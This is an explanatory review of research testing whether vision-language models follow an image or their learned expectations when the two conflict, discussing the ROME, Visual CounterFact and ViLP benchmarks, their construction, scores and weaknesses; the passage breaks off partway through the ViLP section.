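# Whether vision-language models can override visual common sense: the evidence from counter-intuitive scenes

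## What a counter-intuitive image tests

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. When it answers a question about a picture, it may rely on the picture or on what is usually true of such scenes. To find out which, researchers show models pictures that contradict what is usually true. Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2023) assembled 1,563 such pictures for *ROME*. One shows a goldfish lying on a table next to an empty fishbowl, with the question "Is the fish inside the fishbowl?" A model that relies on the picture answers "no", while one that relies on what is usually true answers "yes", because a goldfish pictured with a bowl is almost always inside it.

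The goldfish on the table is a counter-intuitive image, an image that contradicts a strong common expectation. Many papers call this a counterfactual image. The matching normal image, a goldfish swimming in its bowl, serves as the control. The model's prior is the expectation about an object or scene that it learned from its training data, before processing the image.

### How the model arrives at "yes" or "no"

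Most vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, used in a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch looks like. The connecting network converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In Qwen3-VL, this network also merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one.

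The language model then receives the picture and the question as a single sequence. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), patch vectors in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL enter the language model's context just as word vectors do. The language model computes a probability for every possible next word from that sequence, adds one word to the answer, and repeats. For the goldfish question, the answer depends almost entirely on the first word. The patches that show a fish on a table raise the probability of "no", whatever the model has learned about goldfish and bowls raises the probability of "yes", and nothing in the procedure gives the patches priority.

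The parts can differ greatly in size. In an experiment in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), a connector with 50 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) joined an image encoder with 400 million to a language model with 743 billion. The experimenters trained only the connector, so the language model kept what it had learned from text. Most developers now train the encoder and the language model together. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained the connector alone, then all three parts together on data that still included text without pictures. *HII-DPO* (2026) attributes false reports of objects mainly to the imbalance between the encoder and the language model, in which the language model dominates. This explanation is plausible, but a difference in size does not prove it.

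### Two sources of a prior

A language model can learn where goldfish live from text, without seeing a picture. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, studied this kind of learning by training language models on text alone and then attaching an image encoder. In one series, they trained 16 models of equal size, each on text from a single kind of source. Models trained on code, mathematics or academic writing did well on questions about space, depth and number in pictures, and so did models trained on text about food or the arts. Text therefore teaches models a good deal about the visible world, and this prior knowledge mostly helps. When a picture is blurred or half hidden, for example, the usual answer is the best one available.

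The second source is how often objects appear together. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that fish appear with water so often in training data that a model tends to report water around any fish. One established test of this tendency, from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Its hardest version asks about absent objects that most often appear with the ones in the picture. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) chooses absent objects in a similar way. The models it tested did well on objects that were present and on absent objects picked at random, but worse on absent objects that would have suited the scene.

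Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, tried to test the two sources separately. For co-occurrence, they edited one object out of a familiar pair, leaving a skateboard without wheels, for example. For priors about attributes, they changed a typical feature, such as giving a squirrel quills instead of soft fur. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct answered 64.5% of the co-occurrence questions and 55.4% of the attribute questions correctly, while Qwen3.5-27B answered 48.0% and 56.3%. Neither source was stronger for both models. Many of the questions are also misleading, such as one that asks what material the missing wheels are made of, so the scores are a poor measure of the prior alone. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) reports that newer models rarely mention absent objects when they describe a picture freely. Perhaps they now make this error only when a question mentions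 the missing object.

The wording of a question can also push a model towards the usual answer. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate bias in *V-FAT*. They showed models unusual images with a neutral multiple-choice question, and then with a prompt that endorsed the usual answer. Accuracy fell from 62% to 51% for ByteDance's Seed 1.6 but stayed at about 77% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A test of the prior therefore needs a neutral question, such as "Is the fish inside the bowl?", rather than "What is the fish in the bowl doing?", which assumes that the fish is in the bowl.

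### Visual common sense as a frequency

To build a counter-intuitive image, someone has to establish what is usual. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, define visual common sense as knowledge about generic visual concepts, such as that knobs are usually round. Their dataset, ViComTe, covers typical colour, shape, material and size, and also which objects appear together. The researchers took most of it from Visual Genome, a large collection of photographs with labels for the objects and their attributes. For an object *o* and an attribute value *a*, the measure is a simple share:

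share of *a* = (times *o* carries the label *a*) ÷ (times *o* carries any label for that attribute)

ViComTe holds 2,877 object–colour pairs, 1,423 for material and 706 for shape. For some objects, one value accounts for more than 80% of the total, as white does for snow, while others, like penguins, have several common values. Zhou and Lai's team used only objects whose most common value accounted for at least 80%, and chose the rarest value for the picture, such as blue for a tyre. Photographs have no absolute scale, so for size Zhang's group sorted nouns by hand into five classes, typified by pill, book, table, lion and mountain, and paired nouns from different classes.

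ViComTe doesn't cover position. For scenes like the goldfish, *ROME* uses a separate dataset of spatial assertions and its researchers' own judgement, so no ViComTe frequency supports the opening example, though few people would dispute it. ViComTe also omits the number of legs on a dog and other things that people know about objects. *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties* (Kolari, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2025) lists physical state, parts, category and use among them.

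Zhang and colleagues compared their colour data with human judgements and found an average rank correlation of 0.64, against 0.33 for colours counted in Wikipedia text. Among objects with one dominant colour, the most common colour in Visual Genome matched people's choice 80% of the time, compared with 36% for Wikipedia. The difference is due to reporting bias. Writers seldom mention that grass is green, because readers know it, and the most common colour for a penguin in the Wikipedia data is blue, because of a species called the blue penguin. Counts from photographs can also differ from people's expectations, since a "mouse" in Visual Genome is usually a black computer mouse, whereas people asked about the word think of a grey or white animal.

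A count in a dataset is an estimate of what people expect. A model's prior may differ from both the count and people's expectations, so the safest way to determine it is to query the model.

### Why ordinary benchmarks cannot separate seeing from guessing

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and most image benchmarks use photographs of ordinary scenes. Lin and colleagues give the example of a camel in a desert. A model that answers "desert" when asked where camels live may have used the picture or ignored it.

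Accuracy on ordinary images can understate how much two models differ in their use of the picture. Suppose a model reads the answer from the picture in a share *s* of cases and otherwise gives the usual answer, which is correct in a share *g* of cases. Its accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*. For an object at the 80% threshold, *g* is 0.8, so a model that never uses the picture scores 80% and one that uses it half the time scores 90%. On counter-intuitive images the usual answer is always wrong, so *g* is zero and the same models score 0% and 50%, which widens the gap between them from 10 points to 50.

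By 2017, researchers had found that models trained on an early visual question-answering dataset could often answer from the question alone, and they built a more balanced version in response, according to *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026). The usual check is to withhold the image. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested five models this way on 18 widely used benchmarks. The models still answered 66.7% of the questions correctly on AI2D, a set about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level problems. Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Yuan's group explains the rest by wording or options that give the answer away, or by questions that ask for a fact the language model already holds. They removed 40.7% of all 23,250 questions on these grounds.

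Besides common sense, a model can exploit patterns in how a benchmark's questions are written. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes a language model that learned such patterns by training on the text of the questions without the pictures. On VSI-Bench, whose questions follow templates, its score on questions it had not trained on rose by 17.9 points.

The result of a blind test also depends on what the model is told. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) asked four leading models questions about images without attaching the images or mentioning that they were missing. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy and often described images that did not exist. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when it was told there was no image and asked to guess. Blind tests that invite guessing may therefore understate how well a model can do from text alone.

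Some benchmarks hold up much better. Singla and colleagues tested six smaller open models on 540 images. The models answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it. But a blind test measures what a model can do with the question alone. It can't show whether the model follows the image or its prior when they disagree, because on a normal image both support the same answer. Testing that requires an image that conflicts with the prior.

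### Five causes of a wrong answer

A wrong "yes" about the goldfish is still ambiguous because at least five faults could produce it, and each needs its own control.

| Cause of the wrong "yes" | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not pick up where the fish lies | A picture of a wooden block beside the same bowl: "Is the block inside the bowl?" | "Yes", although no expectation favours it |
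| The model picked up the position, but the prior overrode it | The same question about a goldfish in its bowl | Correct here and on every other control, wrong only for the fish on the table |
| The model lacks the common-sense fact | A blank image: "In general, is a goldfish normally inside its fishbowl?" and the same with "outside" | Wrong or contradictory answers |
| The model attached the position to the wrong object | A key in the bowl and a coin beside it: "Is the key inside?" and "Is the coin inside?" | The two answers change places |
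| The model tends to say "yes" | "Is the fish outside the bowl?" and "Is there a bicycle in the picture?" | "Yes" to everything |

Only the second row describes prior override: the model gives the expected answer although the image shows another, and it can answer the same question on a normal image. The term implies that the model had the visual information but its prior outweighed it. *NoLan* (2026) offers some direct evidence that this happens. When LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, was wrong about whether an object was in a picture, its image encoder, tested by itself on the same picture, was usually right. However, that result concerns the presence of objects, and an encoder that registers a fish and a bowl may still represent poorly which is inside which. For the same reason, "Does this image contain a fish?" is too weak a control for the first row.

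For yes-or-no questions, the normal image is a less informative control than it looks. "Yes" is the correct answer for a goldfish in its bowl, so a model that says "yes" to everything passes that control and then fails on the table scene, just as a model would if common sense overrode what it saw. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues score the questions in *ROME* in pairs, giving credit only if the model both denies the usual state and affirms the unusual one. A model that always says "yes" then earns nothing, and one that flips a coin for each answer succeeds a quarter of the time. *ROME* also includes questions about absent objects to check directly for a habit of saying "yes".

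Missing knowledge differs from the other faults because a model that does not associate goldfish with bowls has no such expectation to override the picture with, so its "yes" must have another cause. The control for missing knowledge can mislead, because a model may know the fact and still fail because of the question's wording. Collections of odd pictures also do not all test the same thing. WHOOPS!, a set of strange images by designers, often relies on social norms or on recognising celebrities, so a model can fail there because it lacks knowledge. Winoground also contains some counter-intuitive pictures, but it is a compositional test of whether a model works out which word or attribute belongs to which object. Failing to do so is the fault in the fourth row.

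The form of the question limits what a wrong answer can reveal. Wang and colleagues sort responses into correct answers, expected but wrong answers, and other errors. "Is the fish inside the bowl?" leaves no room for other errors, because the only wrong answer is "yes", which is also the expected one. "Where is the fish?" allows both kinds of error. "In the bowl" is the answer the model's prior favours, while "on the floor" more likely means the model misread the picture.

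## The ROME test of objects, colours, shapes, materials, sizes and positions

Zhou and colleagues published ROME in 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. An earlier collection, WHOOPS!, had tested models on images that defy common sense. It relied on what about 30 designers found odd, whereas most of ROME's scenes are based on counts of what appears in photographs. The six models in the study date from 2021 to 2023, and their language models have at most 7 billion parameters, so their scores are now out of date. The method is still relevant because later researchers built on it or tried to correct it.

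### From a frequency table to a picture

For colour, shape and material, Zhou and colleagues replaced an object's most common value in ViComTe with its rarest, which could be one that never occurred. An orange clementine, for example, became black. For size, they reversed a known relation, so "a deer is larger than a plate" became a deer smaller than a plate. For position, they replaced the preposition in statements such as "a fish inside a fishbowl" with another picked at random from a list.

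Some of these facts have weaker support than others. Zhang and colleagues recorded a colour for an object only if the label appeared more than five times in their photographs, but a material label had to appear just more than twice and a shape label more than once. An object labelled "round" twice, with no other shape label, would therefore meet the 80% threshold for a dominant value. Few people would dispute that clementines are orange, but some of the shape facts may be accidents of labelling.

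The team then gave each colour, shape and material description to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and produced 20 pictures per description, more than 21,000 in all. Many were unusable because image generators are also strongly biased towards ordinary scenes. To remove these, the team used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a sentence. They compared each picture with both the unusual description and the usual one, converted the two similarities into probabilities, and discarded the picture if the unusual description's probability was below 0.8. About 3,500 pictures remained. The filter also removed pictures that were unusual in ways too subtle for CLIP to detect.

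Three human annotators checked the remaining pictures. They first picked the object from three options, then judged whether it had the unusual attribute. The researchers included some mismatched pictures to check that the annotators were paying attention. The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.67 for the objects but only 0.41 for the attributes, so they evidently disagreed quite often about whether a picture showed, say, a square version of a round object. The researchers kept a picture only if all three annotators agreed on both points, which left 1,263, about 6% of those generated.

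This procedure failed for size and position because DALL-E 2 produced too many poor pictures. Two researchers made the 300 images for these categories by hand with Bing Image Creator, trying different descriptions until they were satisfied. The three annotators checked only the automatically generated pictures. The finished set has 1,563 images, with 562 for colour, 310 for shape, 391 for material, 200 for size and 100 for position.

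### The questions about a black clementine

Every question in ROME is a yes-or-no question. Zhou and colleagues chose this format because the models of 2023 gave long, rambling answers to open questions, which a program could not mark reliably. The questions for the black clementine are as follows, slightly shortened.

| Question | Correct answer | Picture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In general, is a clementine normally orange? | Yes | Blank, then the black clementine | CS-L, then CS-VL |
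| In general, is a clementine normally black? | No | Blank, then the black clementine | CS-L, then CS-VL |
| Is a clementine more likely to be orange than black? | Yes | Blank, then the black clementine | CS-L, then CS-VL |
| Is a clementine more likely to be black than orange? | No | Blank, then the black clementine | CS-L, then CS-VL |
| Does this image contain a clementine? | Yes | The black clementine | CI-Obj |
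| In this image, is the clementine orange? | No | The black clementine | CI-AttrRel |
| In this image, is the clementine black? | Yes | The black clementine | CI-AttrRel |

CS-L, the common-sense score based on language, measures whether a model can give the usual fact when the image is blank. The "normally" questions form one pair and the "more likely" questions another, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. The researchers average the credit for each pair over the whole dataset and report the higher average. CS-VL, the common-sense score based on vision and language, uses the same questions and scoring but shows the model the counter-intuitive image. The right answers stay the same, since one black clementine doesn't change what clementines are normally like.

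The other two scores concern the picture itself. CI-Obj is the share of images in which the model confirms that the object is there. Size and position images show two objects, and the model must confirm both. CI-AttrRel, the score that bears on whether a model can override common sense, is the share of images for which the model both denies the usual attribute or relation and affirms the unusual one.

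### What a guesser would score

Suppose a model ignores the picture and the question and says "yes" with probability *p*. It earns CI-AttrRel credit for the clementine only if it says "no" to orange and "yes" to black:

probability of credit = (1 − *p*) × *p*

For a coin flip, *p* is ½ and the expected score is 25%, the highest a guesser can expect. A model that always answers "yes" (*p* = 1) or always answers "no" (*p* = 0) scores 0, and one that answers "yes" nine times in ten has an expected score of 9%. A model that always follows its prior also scores 0, because it answers "yes" to orange and "no" to black. A score well below 25% therefore points to a regular pattern in the model's answers, but not necessarily to reliance on common sense.

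Reporting the better of two pairs barely raises the common-sense scores of a model that guesses, because each pair's average over 1,563 images would be close to 25%. If the researchers had instead given credit for an image whenever either pair was right, random guessing would have scored 1 − (¾)², or about 44%.

The correct answer to every CI-Obj question is "yes", so a model that always says "yes" scores 100%, and random guessing would average 50% on images with a single object.

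### Object recognition and the habit of saying "yes"

All six models scored between 91% and 98% on CI-Obj. Because none of its questions had "no" as the correct answer, Zhou and colleagues added a small check with 20 images of different objects. For each image, they asked whether it contained an object that appeared only in one of the others. The correct answer was always "no".

| Model | Language model | "Yes" to objects shown (CI-Obj, %) | "Yes" to absent objects (%, 20 questions) | Answers that begin with "yes" or "no" (%) |
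|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | 91.88 | 30 | 99.81 |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna, 7 billion | 94.75 | 5 | 95.91 |
| LLaVA | LLaMA, 7 billion | 98.34 | 100 | 39.22 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna, 7 billion | 94.56 | 40 | 99.81 |
| mPLUG-Owl | LLaMA, 7 billion | 97.38 | 65 | 98.78 |
| ALBEF | BERT base | 90.79 | 5 | 100.00 |

LLaVA had the highest score for objects in the picture, 98%, but it also answered "yes" for all 20 objects that were absent, so its score is no evidence that it recognised anything. The researchers drew no conclusion about LLaVA or mPLUG-Owl. They accepted the scores of InstructBLIP and ALBEF, and thought BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 could probably recognise the objects too.

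InstructBLIP and ALBEF each gave one wrong "yes" in 20 questions, but with so few questions, their true rates could be as high as about 25%. The check was also easy, because it used absent objects picked at random, which models reject more easily than absent objects that would suit the scene. Still, the difference between 5% and 100% is too large to be due to chance.

The researchers regard recognising a black clementine as reasoning beyond common sense, since its colour could make the fruit hard to identify. But common sense does not imply that the picture contains no clementine. The object question is more useful as a control. If InstructBLIP recognises the clementine and then calls it orange, the colour error probably did not come from missing the fruit.

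### Attributes and relations

CI-AttrRel scores were much lower, from 0.13% for LLaVA to 63.72% for InstructBLIP. An overall score can hide large differences between types.

| Model | Colour | Shape | Material | Size | Position | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46.26 | 2.00 | 32.23 | 3.00 | 8.00 | 27.80 |
| InstructBLIP | 84.34 | 28.39 | 57.03 | 88.00 | 35.00 | 63.72 |
| LLaVA | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
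| MiniGPT-4 | 8.01 | 0.00 | 7.93 | 3.50 | 0.00 | 5.31 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.89 | 30.00 | 33.76 | 17.50 | 14.00 | 35.83 |
| ALBEF | 50.00 | 1.94 | 60.36 | 70.00 | 33.00 | 44.53 |

(CI-AttrRel in per cent; random answers would earn about 25.)

Colour was the easiest type for BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, while InstructBLIP and ALBEF did best on size. No model scored above 30% on shape, which is barely better than guessing. InstructBLIP scored 84% on colour and 88% on size, far above chance, whereas a model that repeated common sense would have scored 0. So in 2023 a fairly small model could answer from the picture rather than from common sense most of the time, at least for these two types and when the questions named the unusual answer.

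The prior may be strongest for shape, but shape is also where ROME's facts have the weakest support. Annotators agreed moderately on attributes, which suggests that whether an object counts as "square" can also be a matter of opinion. The paper gives no scores by type on normal images, which would show whether models could answer the shape questions when the picture matched the prior.

One example in the paper shows that models can fail in different ways and still get the same score. Zhou and colleagues showed the models a pizza larger than a chair and asked whether the chair was larger than the pizza, and then whether it was smaller. BLIP-2 answered "yes" and "no", as common sense suggests. MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" both times. LLaVA replied that the chair was not larger and then that it was not smaller. InstructBLIP got both right. The other four models all score zero, but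 only BLIP-2 gave the answers that a model would give if common sense overrode what the image shows.

The published scores don't separate these cases, so no one can tell from them how often the models gave the expected but wrong pair of answers. A model that guessed "yes" about 94% of the time would get the same 5.31% as MiniGPT-4, so a score near zero can arise without any influence from common sense. This doesn't prove that MiniGPT-4 was guessing, and its 40% rate of "yes" to absent objects suggests a weaker tendency to say "yes".

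Another problem with LLaVA's result is that strict marking may have lowered it. The marking program counted an answer only if it began with "yes" or "no", and just 39% of LLaVA's answers did, even though the researchers had added the instruction "Please answer yes or no." Almost all its answers about objects began with "yes", so if the 39% covers every type of question, its other answers must have met the rule even less often. Its score of 0.13% represents two images out of 1,563, one for colour and one for position. More lenient marking would not have helped with the pizza, where LLaVA's full answers contradicted each other.

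### How much of the shortfall is override

Zhou and colleagues ran the normal-image control on LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They drew 100 images at random from the colour, shape and material sets and made a normal counterpart for each, such as a yellow banana for a blue one. The correct answer was now "yes" for the usual attribute and "no" for the unusual one.

LLaVA scored 4% on ordinary pictures, so it has not shown that it can do the task, and its failures on unusual pictures are not evidence of override.

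InstructBLIP scored 77% on the normal images and 63.72% on the counter-intuitive ones. It therefore failed on 23% of the normal images, where its prior could only help, and on about 36% of the counter-intuitive ones. If the two sets were otherwise alike, well over half of its failures on counter-intuitive images would be of a kind that also occurs when the image doesn't conflict with the prior. Contradictory answers to the two questions are one likely cause of such failures.

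The 63.72% covers all five types but the normal images cover only three, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Weighting InstructBLIP's colour, shape and material scores by the number of images gives about 62%, so the gap on these types is nearer 15 points than 13. With only 100 normal images, the 77% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and the true gap could plausibly be from 6 to 24 points.

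The mix of types also matters, because InstructBLIP did much better on colour than on shape. If the 100 sampled images included ten more colour images and ten fewer shape images than their share, the expected score on the unusual versions would rise by almost 6 points. A comparison with InstructBLIP's score on the unusual versions of the same 100 images would have avoided this problem, but the researchers do not report that score. They also made the normal images with Bing Image Creator, while CLIP and three annotators had screened the unusual ones, so one set may be clearer than the other.

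Even with perfectly matched images, part of the gap may come from poor perception that common sense normally hides, and only the rest from a prior that outweighs what the model registered. If InstructBLIP misreads the colour of a yellow banana, its prior can still supply the right answer, but the same misreading of a blue banana shows up as an error. BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl and ALBEF had no normal-image control.

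### Common sense that scored below chance

The models did even worse on the questions about common sense itself. When shown a blank image, no model answered more than a third of the question pairs correctly.

| Model | Blank image (CS-L) | Unrelated photograph | Counter-intuitive image (CS-VL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 5.82 | 0.30 | 2.48 |
| InstructBLIP | 32.31 | 35.03 | 9.66 |
| LLaVA | 31.41 | 31.01 | 28.09 |
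| MiniGPT-4 | 10.89 | 6.07 | 4.41 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 28.53 | 25.39 | 18.11 |
| ALBEF | 14.01 | 8.79 | 0.51 |

(Per cent of pairs answered correctly; random answers would earn about 25.)

Ignorance is a poor explanation for these figures. If the models did lack the facts, the whole test would be undermined, because they would have no prior to override. But BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and ALBEF scored well below a coin flip, which suggests that they tended to give the same answer to both questions in a pair. Zhou and colleagues found such contradictions in every model. mPLUG-Owl, for example, contradicted itself about whether a car is normally larger than a towel. The blank image does not explain the figures either, since unrelated photographs from Visual Genome gave similar or slightly lower scores.

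The researchers suspected that the wording of the questions had affected the results, so they asked LLaVA 20 open questions, such as what the common colour of an object is. It gave meaningful common-sense answers to 15 of them (75%), compared with a score of 31% on the yes-or-no pairs. LLaVA's CS-L score therefore understates its common-sense knowledge, but it is hard to tell by how much, because each pair requires two consistent answers rather than one good one. "Meaningful" is also a looser standard than "correct". When asked about the colour of a knife handle, LLaVA replied that it varies, which is sensible but would score nothing on a yes-or-no question that assumes a single usual colour.

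One result in the last column of the table suggests the opposite of prior override. InstructBLIP's common-sense score fell from 32% to 10% when it was shown the counter-intuitive picture, but was 35% with an unrelated photograph, so the content of the picture must have caused the drop. A plausible explanation is that InstructBLIP answered a question about clementines in general as though it were about the black one in the picture, letting the image override common sense where common sense was correct. The scores alone can't confirm this, since a model can also fail a pair by answering "yes" twice, but it is consistent with InstructBLIP following the pictures better than the other models did.

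### What later researchers made of it

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *VLind-Bench* that a failure on an image like ROME's need not come from the prior. It could also come from a general tendency to follow common sense, even when a written description states what the scene contains. ROME has no question that tests for this tendency, but adding a sentence such as "The clementine is black" to a question about its colour would do so. If the model still answered "orange", poor vision would not be the reason.

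ROME also makes little use of the controls it has, because the paper reports each score as a separate average. InstructBLIP passed the common-sense questions for 32% of images and the attribute questions for 64%, so for at least 31% of images it described the picture correctly without having shown that it knew the usual fact. The paper doesn't count the cases that matter most, in which a model knows the usual fact and recognises the object but still answers from common sense instead of from the picture.

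A more recent criticism is that ROME assigns the same prior, or expected answer, to every model. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared the priors of six newer models and found that they agreed on fewer than 80% of questions. For example, a small Qwen model favours "pink" when asked the colour of a dolphin without an image. A pink dolphin would not be counter-intuitive for that model, so a correct answer would not show that it had overridden its prior. The paper instead asks each model every question without the image and treats its answer as the prior. It then counts how often the model keeps to that answer when shown the image, leaving out questions that the model had already answered correctly without it.

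ROME's results show that the six models seldom gave a consistent and correct pair of answers about an unusual attribute. The paper's own conclusion was broader, that most of the models were largely incapable of interpreting counter-intuitive scenes. InstructBLIP did somewhat worse on unusual images than on normal ones, as it would if common sense overrode what the image showed, but the size of the difference is uncertain. For the other five models, the results can't distinguish such override from a habit of saying "yes", contradictory answers or, in LLaVA's case, the effect of the marking rule.

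No one appears to have published scores for newer models on these images. Lin and colleagues cite ROME as earlier work but test recent models on new images, as do Ma and colleagues, who used 24 models and 4,500 images of rare but possible scenes. In the latter test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed its prior in 26% of conflicts. That figure isn't comparable with InstructBLIP's 64%, because the images, questions and scores all differ. FlagEval's *A Preliminary Contamination-Free Evaluation of Reasoning Models* introduces an unrelated benchmark, also called ROME, for reasoning from visual evidence, so scores on that benchmark don't measure performance on the images discussed here.

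## Recoloured, resized and unexpected objects in Visual CounterFact and ViLP

ROME's researchers made normal counterparts for only 100 of its images, using a different tool, so nobody can say exactly how much the unusual content lowered the scores. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reduces this uncertainty by editing photographs. Its dataset, Visual CounterFact, pairs every altered picture with a normal version of the same objects. In one pair, a red strawberry turns blue but keeps its texture and shading. The dataset has 575 colour pairs and 877 pairs in which two objects swap relative sizes, for a total of 2,904 images.

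### How the researchers altered the pictures

To find objects with a typical colour, the team began with an earlier study in which people listed the common attributes of everyday things. They kept an object if at least 30% of participants mentioned the same colour, which gave them 190 objects. They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for the typical colours of the object classes in two large image collections and dropped classes without one, such as clothing. They used Google's image search to find photographs on white backgrounds, and GPT-4o scored each for correct object, correct colour and realism. Of the 575 objects that remained, 218 were animals.

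To choose each new colour, the researchers asked LLaVA-Next, one of the models they later tested, what colour the object is. They picked at random from the five common colours it rated least likely, excluding near matches such as orange for red. The new colour therefore conflicts with the prior of at least one tested model, whereas ROME relied on counts from photographs. The researchers then outlined the object with a segmentation program and changed only the hue inside the outline. They wrote separate rules for black and grey objects, which have almost no hue to change.

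For size, GPT-4o estimated each object's height and width, and the researchers multiplied the two. They then paired objects whose results differed by at least a factor of ten. The pictures reverse the real sizes, so a squirrel appears beside a larger cherry in one and beside a smaller alligator in another. The larger object measures 250 by 250 pixels and the smaller one 80 by 80, so the larger has about ten times the area. Both stand on the same dashed line so that the smaller one doesn't look further away.

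### Two questions about a blue strawberry

Golovanevsky and colleagues asked two questions about each picture. For example, the right answer to "What color is this strawberry?" is "blue" for the altered image and "red" for the original, while the right answer to "What color are most strawberries?" is "red" for both.

Only the blue strawberry shows whether a model is reading the picture or relying on its prior. If the model always follows its prior, it answers "red" to both questions and gets only the "most" question right. If it always describes the picture, it answers "blue" to both and gets only the "this" question right.

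The size questions work the same way. The dataset's public page, *Visual Counterfact*, gives the examples "Which object is bigger in this image, the fly or the strawberry?" and "Are strawberries bigger than flies?"

The team tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each.

| Model | Attribute | "This", altered image | "This", normal image | "Most", altered image | "Most", normal image |
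|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | Colour | 81.74 | 82.09 | 37.91 | 84.17 |
| LLaVA-Next | Size | 82.16 | 89.91 | 32.16 | 89.51 |
| Qwen2-VL | Colour | 83.65 | 85.22 | 47.48 | 87.13 |
| Qwen2-VL | Size | 94.01 | 98.18 | 23.15 | 96.64 |
| Janus-Pro | Colour | 82.61 | 86.78 | 43.30 | 84.52 |
| Janus-Pro | Size | 81.70 | 87.74 | – | – |

(Accuracy in per cent. "Most" stands for all questions about what is generally true.)

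On "this" questions, the models answered correctly for 82–94% of the altered images, only 0.4 to 8 percentage points below their accuracy on the normal ones. For LLaVA-Next on colour questions, the difference was two images out of 575. Most of the remaining errors were disagreements about the name of a hue, such as gold or orange, which a model can make whether or not the colour is unusual.

Override may have been more common than a small gap suggests, because altering the images can make some objects easier to name, which offsets errors on objects where the prior outweighed the picture. A French horn, for example, is gold or silver in the normal picture and red in the altered one, and red is easier to name. The answer key may favour the normal images, though, since it accepts red, green or yellow for a normal apple but only blue for the altered one. The models' errors of all kinds on altered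 images came to no more than about 18%, so override can't have been more common than that.

### When one odd picture changes a general fact

On the "most" questions, accuracy was 84–97% on normal images and 23–47% on altered ones in the five cases with figures in the table. The questions were worded the same way for both, so the change of picture must have caused the drop. Random guessing would score 50% on size questions with two possible answers. Qwen2-VL scored 23% on these, so it must have been systematically following the picture, and LLaVA-Next's 32% suggests the same.

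This is the opposite of prior override, because a single picture overrides the models' knowledge of what is generally true. InstructBLIP's common-sense scores on ROME suggested the same error. Visual CounterFact is stronger evidence because each question also has a normal picture as a control.

The control has a weakness, however, because a model can take the colour from the normal picture without knowing that most strawberries are red. The dataset also includes dog breeds such as the Sealyham terrier, and a model that doesn't know a breed's usual colour has some reason to rely on the picture. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for strawberries and bananas, though. Golovanevsky and colleagues decoded LLaVA-Next's answers layer by layer and also found that the usual colour gained probability before the pictured colour overtook it.

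The wording may explain part of the drop for size. "Are strawberries bigger than flies?" contains neither "most" nor "usually", so beside a picture of a huge fly it could be read as a question about the picture. The colour question is less ambiguous because it says "most", and accuracy on it fell by 40–46 points, compared with 57 and 73 points on the size questions. Even the smaller drop for colour is too large for ambiguity alone to explain.

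A later test with different wording found the same pattern. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, used 469 of the colour images and asked five models what colour the object was "here" and what colour it was "usually". On "here" questions, recolouring lowered accuracy by at most 7.3 points. On "usually" questions, the models were right for 92–96% of the original images, but the altered images produced these scores:

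| Model | Parameters | "Usually", altered image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 55.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7 billion | 21.7 |
| PaliGemma | 3 billion | 32.4 |
| PaliGemma | 10 billion | 44.6 |

The larger model did better in both families that had two sizes, but LLaVA-NeXT did much worse than the Qwen model of the same size, so size isn't the only factor. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models often perceive the unusual colour and know the usual one, but have difficulty choosing between them. This implies that better perception alone would not correct the error on "usually" questions.

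### ViLP's unexpected objects

Both datasets described so far change an attribute of an object and name that object in the question. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) mostly asks models to identify the object itself. Its benchmark, ViLP, has 300 questions, each with three images. The usual answer is right for one image, and a different unexpected answer is right for each of the other two. One question begins "Flamingos often stand on one leg" and then asks which pink animal is doing so in the water. The three images show a flamingo, a tiger and a penguin.

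The first sentence states a general fact that contains the usual answer, and the researchers test every question with and without it. They call it a distractor because it should mislead a model when the picture shows the tiger or the penguin.

Luo's group describe a good question in terms of probabilities. If *Q* is the question and *I* one of the two unusual images, then:

- *P*(usual answer | *Q*) should be high, and *P*(unexpected answer | *Q*) low.
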